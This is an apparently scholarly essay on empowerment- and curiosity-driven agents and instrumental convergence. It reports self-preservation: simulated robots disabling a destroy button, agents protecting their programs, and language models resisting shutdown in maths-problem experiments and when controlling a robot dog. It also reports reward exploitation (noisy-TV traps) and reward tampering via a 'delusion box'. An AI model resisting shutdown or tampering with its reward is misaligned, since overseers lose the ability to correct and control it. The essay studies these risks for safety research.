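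A robot that adds up its empowerment over a long future would do better. It would get only 40 bits in total by staying put until the battery died, but 208 by spending four steps in the corner at 2 bits each and then 50 steps in the middle of the room at 4 bits each.

### What empowered agents have done

In 2011, Jung, Polani and Stone extended empowerment to continuous movements and to agents that have to learn how their surroundings work. In one of their simulations, a pendulum swung itself up and balanced, although its reward included no term for being upright. A small push can send an upright pendulum either way, so it can reach more positions than one hanging at the bottom.

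Mohamed and Rezende (2015) used neural networks to approximate empowerment in simulated worlds with hazards. One agent placed a brick to hold back flowing lava, and another learned to keep away from a predator. Blocking the lava is more elaborate self-protection than dodging it, because the agent changed its surroundings to keep them usable.

Salge and colleagues studied such changes in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft. The agent could move itself and the blocks, and it valued positions from which it could reach many other locations. Agents with different bodies left behind recognisably different structures. When the world contained hazards, the agent first made changes that kept it alive, then changes that made more of the world accessible.

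To save time, the agent tried only a random sample of action sequences and counted the places they reached. This can miss places that few sequences reach. If 91 per cent of sequences end in one place and 1 per cent end in each of nine others, a sample of 100 will find about 6.7 of the ten places on average. The agent would then estimate its empowerment at around 2.7 bits instead of 3.3. Because each sample differs, the same agent could adapt to the same world in different ways, which Salge and colleagues sometimes found useful. For the same reason, an engineer could not predict from the reward exactly what the agent would build.

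Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated groups in which each agent maximised its own empowerment and treated the others' actions as interference. The smallest group was two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon, each able to turn only its own hinge. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum.

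Holding the other pendulum back earned no direct reward. It may have been a means to more control, or only a side effect of the stronger pendulum standing up while tied to a weaker one. Replacing the weaker pendulum with a dead weight could test this. If the stronger one moved in the same way, that would suggest a side effect.

The larger group was a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. Without empowerment, they all ended up moving in the same direction, and each lost most of its control over its heading. With empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions. A similar drive, which rewards agents for the number of different views they could reach, had earlier produced ordinary flocks that moved together. Shah and colleagues attribute much of the difference to what the agents sense, so a small design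 choice can apparently reverse a group's behaviour.

Hardly any of this work has involved physical robots. The agents that balanced, blocked lava and formed streams were all simulated. In 2013, Salge and colleagues knew of one basic test on a physical robot, an AIBO robot dog. The test used data from the robot to identify which situations changed the effects of its actions, so it tested perception, not how an empowered robot would behave. The following year, they cited a single case of empowerment controlling a physical robot.

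### Empowerment and power

Empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can bring about, and not on whether any of them is worth having. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues define power by how well an agent could expect to do if its goal were still unknown. As Thorstad sets it out, the definition is

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

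$R$ is a reward function drawn from a range of possibilities, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent receives the reward for its present state whatever it does next. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

To compare the two measures, suppose the robot can move in one step to any of $N$ states and stay there forever, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The robot's power is then the average of the highest available reward, which is $N/(N+1)$.

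| Position | Outcomes | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Corner | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| Middle of the room | 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 |
| Somewhere with far more options | 256 | 8 bits | 0.996 |

Both measures rank the positions in the same order, but empowerment rises much more with extra options. Going from 16 outcomes to 256 doubles the robot's empowerment but raises its power by only about 6 per cent. An agent with an ordinary goal soon has most of the options it needs, but one rewarded for empowerment still has a strong reason to seek more.

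Turner and colleagues prove that if the options in one state include a relabelled copy of the options in another, the first state offers at least as much power for most reward functions. They also prove that, under similar conditions, moving towards the larger set of options tends to be optimal. They count "most" over the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can shut down for good or enter a room with two states, either of which it can then stay in. Three different rewards can be assigned to these three states in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, a sufficiently far-sighted agent does better by staying on.

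The theorems assume a finite number of states, rewards that depend on the state and add up over time with a discount, and an agent that acts optimally. Shutdown counts as a disadvantage because the model usually represents it as a single state that leads nowhere else. The model does not cover how training gives an agent one reward function rather than another.

Thorstad bases an objection on that omission. A real agent has particular values, and how it would act if someone shuffled them is weak evidence of how it will act. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her did not avoid the opposite preference by luck alone. Likewise, an agent that has learned well from reasonable training might be very unlikely to end up with most of the shuffled values.

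This doesn't apply to an agent rewarded for empowerment, because its reward is already known and being switched off gets the lowest possible score. But the theorem isn't needed to explain such an agent's aversion to shutdown, which follows directly from the definition of the reward.

Another of Thorstad's arguments has an odd result when applied to empowerment. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between freely but never leave. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents should want to go there. If they would, the problem has an easy solution, and if they wouldn't, counting options is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

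A robot driven by empowerment would probably enter Dreamland. If Dreamland had 64 states that the robot could observe and choose between, it would give the robot 6 bits of empowerment, compared with 4 in the middle of the room. The robot would be harmless there, though of no use to its owners. But it would still lose all its empowerment if someone cut the power, so it would not be indifferent to being switched off.

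Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and this applies equally to robots driven by empowerment. A robot could score well by standing in an open space with a full battery. How much more control it sought would depend on how much it could get, how far ahead it looked and what it was able to do.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* takes a more general approach, measuring power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer it. If the position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to prefer it. Survival generally counts as an increase in power, because an agent that stays alive can either act or do nothing, and doing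 nothing has roughly the same result as its death.

Most real choices are less clear-cut, because they open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. A case with four possible outcomes shows why. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other three equally likely. Another option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome it chooses to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each.

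| | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value if three outcomes are good (1) and one is bad (0) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expected value if one outcome is good (1) and three are bad (0) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |

An agent that is easy to please should take the first option, and one that is hard to please should take the second. Empowerment ranks the first option higher in either case, so it can't reliably predict what agents with other goals will want. But an agent rewarded for empowerment will choose the first option, so Tarsney's result limits predictions about robots with unknown goals, not about a robot known to have this reward.

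The two approaches agree again in the extreme case. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have the highest possible empowerment and could also satisfy any goal. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive for agents with a real chance of getting close to such complete control, which a household robot does not have.

One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could change the toppings just by asking. Each then has complete power over the pizza. Sharing control is harder for the linked pendulums, because each one's movements interfere with the other's.

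### Rewarding a robot for people's control

If control is so widely useful, a designer could reward a robot for the control people have. Salge and Polani proposed this in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). Their robot would look after a person's empowerment, its own empowerment and the person's influence over the robot. These correspond loosely to Asimov's laws about protecting people, surviving and obeying orders. The robot would not need to understand the wording of those laws or know what the person wanted.

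Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace empowerment with a measure based on goals. With their preferred settings, a person's power is

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^2$$

where $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that person $h$ would reach goal $g$ if they had that goal. The sum covers many possible goals, and the robot does not try to guess which one the person actually has. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable choices. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, has 0 bits. Ordinary empowerment would give both people 1 bit.

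To combine several people's power, the robot's reward sums $-2^{-W_h}$ over everyone. Two people with 1 bit each contribute $-0.5 - 0.5 = -1$. If the robot takes away one person's last bit, that person contributes $-1$. The other person's contribution is always below zero, so the total falls below $-1$ however much power the other person gains. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly because it protects a person's last choice in this way.

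One test of the objective used a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and a green square. Only the robot could use the key, and it did not know that the person wanted to reach the square. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Fetching the key earned no reward in itself, so this was instrumental behaviour, though of the kind the designers hoped for.

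*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) predicts several other helpful habits. A robot that can offer someone a menu of any size stops adding options once the extra choice would cause too many mistakes, whereas plain empowerment would favour ever longer menus. If people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and are in little hurry, the robot waits for an order and one confirmation before doing something irreversible.

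The same objective leads to self-protection. In one of the 2026 models, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either one. The person can do more with the robot's help than without it, so destroying the robot would permanently reduce their power. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for most settings of the model, the robot will disable the destroy button. It will usually leave the pause button working, unless the person seems too likely to use the buttons or would lose too much while the robot was paused.

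Unlike a robot rewarded for its own empowerment, a robot that maximises people's control gets no reward simply for staying in operation. It protects itself because it expects to be useful, which makes its self-protection instrumental. The behaviour is not unintended, since Heitzig and Potham include self-protection in a list of what such a system would do. The robot still has an incentive to resist being destroyed, but its behaviour now depends heavily on its judgement of its own usefulness. If it overestimated how much people needed it, it might disable the pause button too.

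They acknowledge other risks. A robot doing research for people might make discoveries that only it could understand, and so gain more power than those people did. It might also mislead people about how others will behave if false beliefs helped them coordinate. These predictions come from theory, and the grid world with one person and one door could not test them.

### Helping one person at another's expense

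A robot that reliably increases one person's control can still reduce other people's. Shah and colleagues saw a version of this in a simulated flock where 99 members tried to maximise the empowerment of one leader. The leader gained freedom by moving against the rest of the flock, while the others lined up with each other and gave up their freedom of direction.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied the problem more systematically. Their simulated worlds were 5-by-5 grids with walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help the user. The user and the bystander each planned a route to a goal square and received a new goal after reaching it. The assistant was not told either agent's goals, and its reward did not include the bystander.

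The researchers measured how much the bystander's next three actions affected what happened afterwards, and added this up over an episode. They then compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random:

$$D_B = J_B(\text{random assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

$J_B$ is the bystander's total empowerment, so a positive $D_B$ means the trained assistant left the bystander with less control than a random one would have. One version of the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with it. Each type of assistant ran in 100 random layouts.

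| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost control: maximising user's empowerment | Bystander lost control: inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body in the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The middling percentages are less alarming than they look, because the definition counts any loss of control, however small, and an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could score close to 50 per cent. The 96 per cent is much harder to explain this way, but it belongs to the assistant that inferred goals. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The assistant that maximised empowerment modelled the bystander's movements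 as random, so it had less to gain by stopping them.

The assistants' behaviour in the worst layouts is more informative than the averages. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stayed in it. In a third layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but left it, because the user never needed to go there.

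A robot can reduce people's power without seeking power over them. None of these assistants gained reward from the bystander's loss. Some of the harm may have been a means of helping the user, as freezing seems to have been, but leaving someone trapped in a corner was neglect.

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding the user's and bystander's empowerment with equal weights. In 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result. The robot would also need to know what every bystander could do, which is unrealistic in a crowded room. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to whoever has least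 power, so it might protect someone trapped in a corner better than a simple sum would. However, their grid-world test included only one person.

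## How curious agents produce their own reward

Random noise gives no reward to a robot rewarded for control, but a robot rewarded for prediction error can get reward from the noise for as long as it lasts. If the second robot can also switch the noise on, it can produce its own reward and may stop exploring anything else.

### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose a television shows either a black picture or a white one, at random, each time a curious robot presses the remote control.

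1. If black counts as 0 and white as 1, the robot's best prediction is 0.5. It is wrong by 0.5 every time, so each press earns 0.5 squared, or 0.25.
2. Practice doesn't help, because nothing in the earlier pictures reveals the next one. The reward stays at 0.25.
3. Everywhere else, the reward shrinks as the robot learns. A new room might pay 0.6 a step at first but only 0.05 once the robot knows it well.
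4. When everything nearby pays less than 0.25, the robot does best to keep pressing.

The robot may stay at the television even if it knows of somewhere more interesting. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the button forever is worth 25. Suppose an unexplored room lies 20 steps away, down a corridor that gives a reward of 0.05 per step. The room gives 0.6 per step for 20 steps, until the robot has learned it. Visiting the room and then returning to the button is worth about 24.1, so the robot should stay. If the room remained interesting for 30 steps, the trip would be worth about 26.6 and the robot should go.

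Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forwards, turn 15 degrees to either side, or do nothing. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and none for anything else. An agent trained on that point alone never found the goal, while agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel.

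The learning curves show the average points per episode, which in this maze is how often the agent reached the goal. The curve for the agent without curiosity stays at zero. The curves for curious agents rise, but far more slowly when the maze contains the television. Some of the agents in the maze with the television eventually learned to reach the goal consistently, probably because an agent that happens on the goal a few times has another reward to weigh against the television. The curves show how much the television slowed learning, but not how long the agents spent changing channels.

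One of the two versions of curiosity in this test was supposed to ignore irrelevant noise. It predicted only the image features that helped identify the agent's last action, which should exclude anything the agent can't affect. The remote control put the noise under the agent's control, so the filter no longer excluded it.

### Noise that nobody planted

The experimenters put the television in the maze on purpose, but curious agents have also found sources of noise that nobody meant to provide. In their work on network distillation, Burda and colleagues also ran agents with ordinary prediction-error curiosity on Montezuma's Revenge. They used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers do this to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves.

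Sticky actions also mean that an agent near the edge of a room can't predict whether its next step will take it through, and the two possible screens look completely different. The trained agent went back and forth between two rooms, where the prediction error never went away, and averaged 400 points. An agent with no curiosity reward averaged 2,497, and one with the distillation bonus averaged 8,152. Curious agents in Private Eye and Pitfall! behaved similarly.

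OpenAI compared such an agent to a gambler at a slot machine, but also reported that the same weakness seemed to help in the game Bowling. The scoreboard there flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict. The curious agent played better than agents trained on the score, perhaps because it was bowling strikes to see the flashing.

A curious agent can score well in a game even when it is producing its own reward instead of exploring. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports an example in Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car around a maze and robs banks. The banks move to random places when the car leaves the maze and comes back. The curious agent continually drove in and out, dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the explosions or the banks' new positions. Banks sometimes reappeared on top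 of the car, which raised the score even as the agent covered much less of the maze.

These are all cases of reward exploitation, not tampering. The agents did not alter the reward calculation, and their observations were correct, because the television did change channels and the getaway car did leave the maze. The behaviour is not instrumental either, because the surprise itself earns the reward.

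Some later tests are harder to classify as exploitation or tampering. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next game frame with randomly chosen photographs. Without any change to the program, choosing this action counts as exploitation if the photographs represent a television that fills the agent's view, or as tampering if they represent a camera fault, because the agent is then corrupting its own input.

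### Remedies and what they cost

The remedies are meant to reward only the prediction errors that an agent can reduce by learning. The oldest is to reward learning progress, which is zero for a television showing random images. Burda and colleagues objected that such methods take a lot of computation and are hard to scale.

A recent version of this reward requires fewer resources. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train one network to predict the next observation and a second to estimate how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of the estimated old error minus the logarithm of the current error. They use the second network because a comparison with a single earlier model can give a negative result even when the agent has learned something. They prove that, if the noise is normally distributed, the reward is zero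 when the agent has learned nothing.

Network distillation, in which the agent learns to copy a fixed network's output for each screen, takes little computation. Mavor-Parker and colleagues showed that it is vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem, although OpenAI had described it as immune. When an action brought up random photographs, agents using distillation got stuck too. A television that draws on thousands of pictures can keep showing the agent something it has never seen, while one with ten channels soon becomes familiar.

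Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Their network predicts both the next observation and how far that prediction is likely to be off because of randomness. For a single feature of the observation, the reward is

$$r_t = (s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1})^2 - \eta\,\hat{\sigma}^2_{t+1}$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the prediction, $\hat{\sigma}^2_{t+1}$ is the predicted variance and $\eta$ sets how much of it to subtract. For the black-and-white television, the squared error is 0.25 and so is the variance. With $\eta = 1$, the reward is zero. In simulated grids of four and six rooms, a noisy television hardly affected these agents, while it greatly reduced the number of places that ordinary curious agents visited.

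The subtraction works only if the variance estimate is accurate. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where a curious agent is supposed to go. An agent that overestimates the noise will give up on something it could have learned, while one that underestimates it will linger on the noise. In a test with pictures of handwritten digits, Hou and colleagues found that this method took about 400 training steps to stop rewarding random changes, compared with about 150 for their own method.

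They also compared several methods on a task in which a car moves in a valley. An extra control froze the car and fed the agent random numbers instead of its true position and speed. The table shows the share of possible positions and speeds that each agent reached.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
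| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Network distillation error | 45.5% | 28.0% | 39% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |
| Prediction error in features linked to its own actions | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

Without noise, the agent rewarded for learning progress achieved about 15 percentage points less coverage than the best methods in the table. With noise, it had the highest coverage, but its lead over disagreement was small for an average of five runs, and its results varied a lot from run to run. The method that subtracts the noise did badly even when there was none, which may reflect how Hou and colleagues set it up for this task more than the idea itself.

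A fourth remedy is to reward information gain, which is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its world works. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents this as a measure of the uncertainty that more data can remove. It is appealing in theory, but Hou and colleagues point out that calculating it takes a lot of computing power when the observations are images. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* estimates information gain from how often the agent has met similar situations, and adds a penalty for randomness. Once the agent has learned its surroundings, the penalty steers it towards more predictable places, so it should avoid the television.

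### Noise in a physical robot

A physical robot encounters noise even away from televisions. Its camera image is grainy, its wheels slip, and slack in its gears can make the same command move an arm by different amounts. That slack has much the same effect as sticky actions. A robot rewarded for prediction error might learn to hold a cup at the edge of a table, where a tiny difference in movement determines whether the cup falls.

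A robot could also get stuck watching its own arm, which changes a large part of the image whenever it swings past the camera. If the robot senses its joint angles, it can learn to predict these changes and should lose interest. If it doesn't, the arm keeps appearing without warning. Burda and colleagues note that missing information or a weak prediction model can hold an agent's attention just as real randomness does. Subtracting the estimated noise would stop the robot from watching its arm, but only by treating the arm as unpredictable, so the robot might never learn to use it.

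*Learning What Matters* (2026), on robot exploration, notes that the two kinds of uncertainty are distinct in theory but often overlap in practice. It also stresses that real-world interaction takes a lot of resources. For example, Hou and colleagues' agent began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for network distillation. At the three steps a second of Hester and Stone's seated Nao robot, 20 million steps would take 77 continuous days.

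Hou, Burda, Mavor-Parker and their colleagues all ran their tests in simulation, although Hou and colleagues recommend their method for real-world environments. The main reason to expect noise traps in physical robots is therefore how the reward works. That reason seems strong for plain prediction error, but for the newer rewards its strength depends on how well a robot can estimate its own noise.

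### A box that rewrites the agent's inputs

A curious robot that could change what its sensors report would not need to find a television to get unpredictable input. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. The agent can program the box to change all the agent's observations in any way, and so tamper with the inputs to its reward.

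Their agents are idealised ones modelled on AIXI, and no real computer could run them. The four agents differ in what they try to maximise:

- The reward-seeking agent maximises a reward signal between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations.
- The goal-seeking agent tries to achieve one goal, which it judges by its observations, as soon as possible.
- The prediction-seeking agent maximises the number of its observations that it predicts correctly.
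- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible explanations of its world as it can.

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. It may first have to become confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it does not use it. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if not, so its expected reward is at least $P$. If it doesn't try, it gets $\bar{r}$ if the box exists and at best 1 if not. Using the box is certain to be the better choice when

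$$P > P\bar{r} + (1 - P), \qquad \text{which means} \qquad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

The threshold is two thirds when the average reward is 0.5 and about 0.91 when it is 0.9, so an agent that already earns a high average reward needs to be surer of the box.

These are upper limits because they are derived from the worst case for trying the box and the best case for leaving it alone. A more realistic agent might earn 0.5 when it ignores the box and 0.4 when it tries to use a box that isn't there. Trying then has the higher expected reward when $P + 0.4(1 - P) > 0.5$, which holds for any $P$ above one sixth.

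The goal-seeking agent can use the box to show itself the observations that count as success. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If faking success takes 2 steps and real success takes 10, the agent will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 256 chance that the box exists. The prediction-seeking agent makes the box produce a simple, repetitive sequence, which it can predict without error.

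The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the delusion box because it wrote the box's program and already knows its output. Suppose the agent is considering 1,000 possible worlds, each with a delusion box. A sequence it has programmed would look the same in all of them, so watching it rules out none. Ten observations of the real world that each ruled out half the remaining worlds would leave about one. The agent may still use the box occasionally, for instance to find out how it works, so Ring and Orseau claim only that it will not use the box consistently.

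This result does not apply to robots driven by prediction error. The idealised agent can work out everything its own program will produce, but a real robot's prediction model is limited. The robot could easily set up something the model can't predict, such as a random number generator feeding its camera input, and surprise itself indefinitely. A robot rewarded for learning progress or information gain is closer to Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker, but only if it recognises the random numbers as noise.

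### How tampering could lead to self-protection

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that gives itself the maximum reward still has something to lose, so it may not be harmless even if it wants nothing more from the world. They extend the thought experiment by making the agent's own program part of the world, where other things can change it.

Their clearest argument covers a special case. The agent can run only its original program or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report zero reward. The box can fake the reward without changing the agent's other information. The original program then earns 1 at every step and the simpleton earns 0. Over 100 steps, an agent that stays unaltered for 70 earns 70 points, and nothing it achieves in the outside world can add to that. The reward-seeker therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program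 intact.

This self-protection is instrumental, because survival matters only for keeping the faked reward coming. It could also be more single-minded than a cleaning robot's efforts to avoid being switched off, because a robot that fakes its reward has no other work to do. However, the strict equivalence holds for an agent that already knows how its world works and has only the two possible programs. Ring and Orseau expect it to apply more widely, but they offer arguments rather than formal proofs.

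The goal-seeker usually has to replace what it sees to fake success, so it may first look for somewhere safe. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might do this by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker can't watch for danger without making some prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also has a reason to stop others from altering it, since it would learn nothing as a simpleton, but even if it stays intact, it has to keep finding things out.

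### What a robot would need in order to tamper

To tamper with its reward, a real robot would need access to the program that calculates the reward or to the sensors that supply that program with data. It would also need to connect the change with the reward that follows, either by predicting the effect with a model or by causing it accidentally often enough to learn the connection. The benefit would have to last long enough to justify the effort.

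A robot can tamper with a curiosity reward in more ways than with most other rewards. Besides changing the reward value directly, it could shake its camera to create noise, or stop its prediction model from learning. If it could erase that model, the whole house would become surprising again. The kind of tampering that increases reward depends on the drive. Covering the lens would work for a robot that avoids surprise, but one that seeks prediction error would soon get little reward from it, because a dark image is easy to predict.

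The curiosity-driven robots tested so far did not have this kind of access. Neither the AIBO on its play mat nor the seated Nao had an action that could edit its reward program. The Nao came closest to affecting a sensor when it moved its pink-taped hand into the camera's view, but the camera correctly recorded a pink hand. The simulated agents could act only inside their simulated worlds. None of them tampered, but this is almost no evidence about what a robot with the necessary access would do.

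A household robot with two arms and a camera on its head would have part of that access from the start, because it could touch its own lens. It might learn from just a few accidental knocks that touching the lens produces surprising images.

### Would a curious AI be safe for people?

Two well-known figures in AI have argued that curiosity would make advanced systems friendly, or at least harmless. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who proposed some of the earliest curiosity rewards, makes the more limited claim. In *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (The Hindu, 2017), he predicted that AI systems will be fascinated by people until the systems understand life and civilisation. After that, he expected them to be more interested in each other and to move out into space, where there is far more sunlight to use.

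Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, goes further. In 2023, Fortune quoted his theory that a "maximally curious" AI is probably the safest kind, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Musk argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. He said wiping people out would free enough resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, and would destroy information the AI could not get back. He called these outcomes probabilities, not certainties.

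Part of this argument is sound. An agent that values future learning has a reason not to destroy something it has yet to understand, and people are complicated enough to stay interesting for a long time. But this protection may run out, because an agent rewarded for learning progress should lose interest in something once it understands it. Schmidhuber himself said in the *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI systems would be fascinated by life at first, then lose interest once they understood it.

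Schmidhuber thinks people would be safe even if AI lost interest in them. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he makes a comparison with ants, which people find fairly uninteresting but have not killed off. Yet he accepted in his interview with The Hindu that people have exterminated many species by accident. An AI that had lost interest in people could harm them in the same way, by using land or energy they needed.

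Being interesting may not protect people either. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but that "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious robot that can already predict its owner's morning routine learns little by watching it again, but might learn more by hiding the car keys. Patel objected to Musk's comparison between people and bare rock because an AI could also compare people with whatever else it might make from the same materials, and might find that more interesting. Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would add little, but this doesn't address an AI that makes something new.

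Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, because it keeps engaging with the real world instead of deceiving itself. This shows that the agent would do what its designers specified, but it does little to show that the agent would be safe, because the specification doesn't mention people. An agent could earn its reward without deceiving itself and still take a person's home apart to see how it was built.

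Fixing the noisy-TV problem could make a robot more dangerous. A robot that spends all day changing channels is useless, but it leaves people's belongings alone. Once it learns to ignore noise, it will go back to whatever it can still learn from, including cupboards, pets and people.

Musk's argument also implies that a curious AI would have a reason to preserve itself. "You can't understand the universe if you don't exist," Musk told Patel, and he added that such an AI would want to extend the lifespan and scale of intelligence. This is very close to instrumental convergence, although Musk presents it as an advantage. He also told Patel that people will not be able to control AI vastly more intelligent than they are. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, reports that Musk repeated this to employees in August as a reason to build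 such AI before other companies do. If people did lose control, they would have to rely on the AI's curiosity to protect them, and that curiosity would also give the AI reason to resist being switched off or changed.

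## Robots run by language models, and what models without bodies do

A robot controlled by a language model is not intrinsically motivated. It receives no reward for novelty, learning, control or predictability, so it can't show what a curious robot would do. It is a useful comparison because researchers have looked directly for self-protection and reward-seeking in language models, while the teams that built curious robots seldom looked for either.

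### From camera images to movement commands

The control system is usually a loop. A program sends the model the latest camera image and a written description of the task. The model outputs text that includes a command, such as "turn left 30 degrees". The program converts the command into motor signals, the robot moves, and the camera takes another picture.

No step in this loop computes a reward, and the model's internal settings normally stay the same. A language model gets its dispositions from training, first on large amounts of text and then on tasks such as writing software, whereas the Khepera's controller evolved on the robot it drove. If a language model resists being switched off while controlling a robot, it probably had that tendency beforehand. It might be imitating stories about robots, applying a habit of finishing software tasks despite obstacles, or inferring that a robot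 can't finish its task once it is off.

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

Experiments on models without bodies are easier to repeat than experiments on robots, and researchers can change one condition at a time. These experiments are therefore a better guide to what causes unintended instrumental behaviour.

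### Resisting shutdown or misreading instructions

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, each model worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, it received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

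These models had a task to complete and no indication that the shutdown mattered more than the answers. When the user's message also told them to comply with a shutdown request, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 per cent when the instructions made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent when they gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction.

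Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that conflicting instructions might explain why the models resisted shutdown. When they told three leading models that continuing to ask for the next problem would let the shutdown happen, resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they said the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace the models and they would be wiped. If the models had a drive to survive, that reason should have made them resist more.

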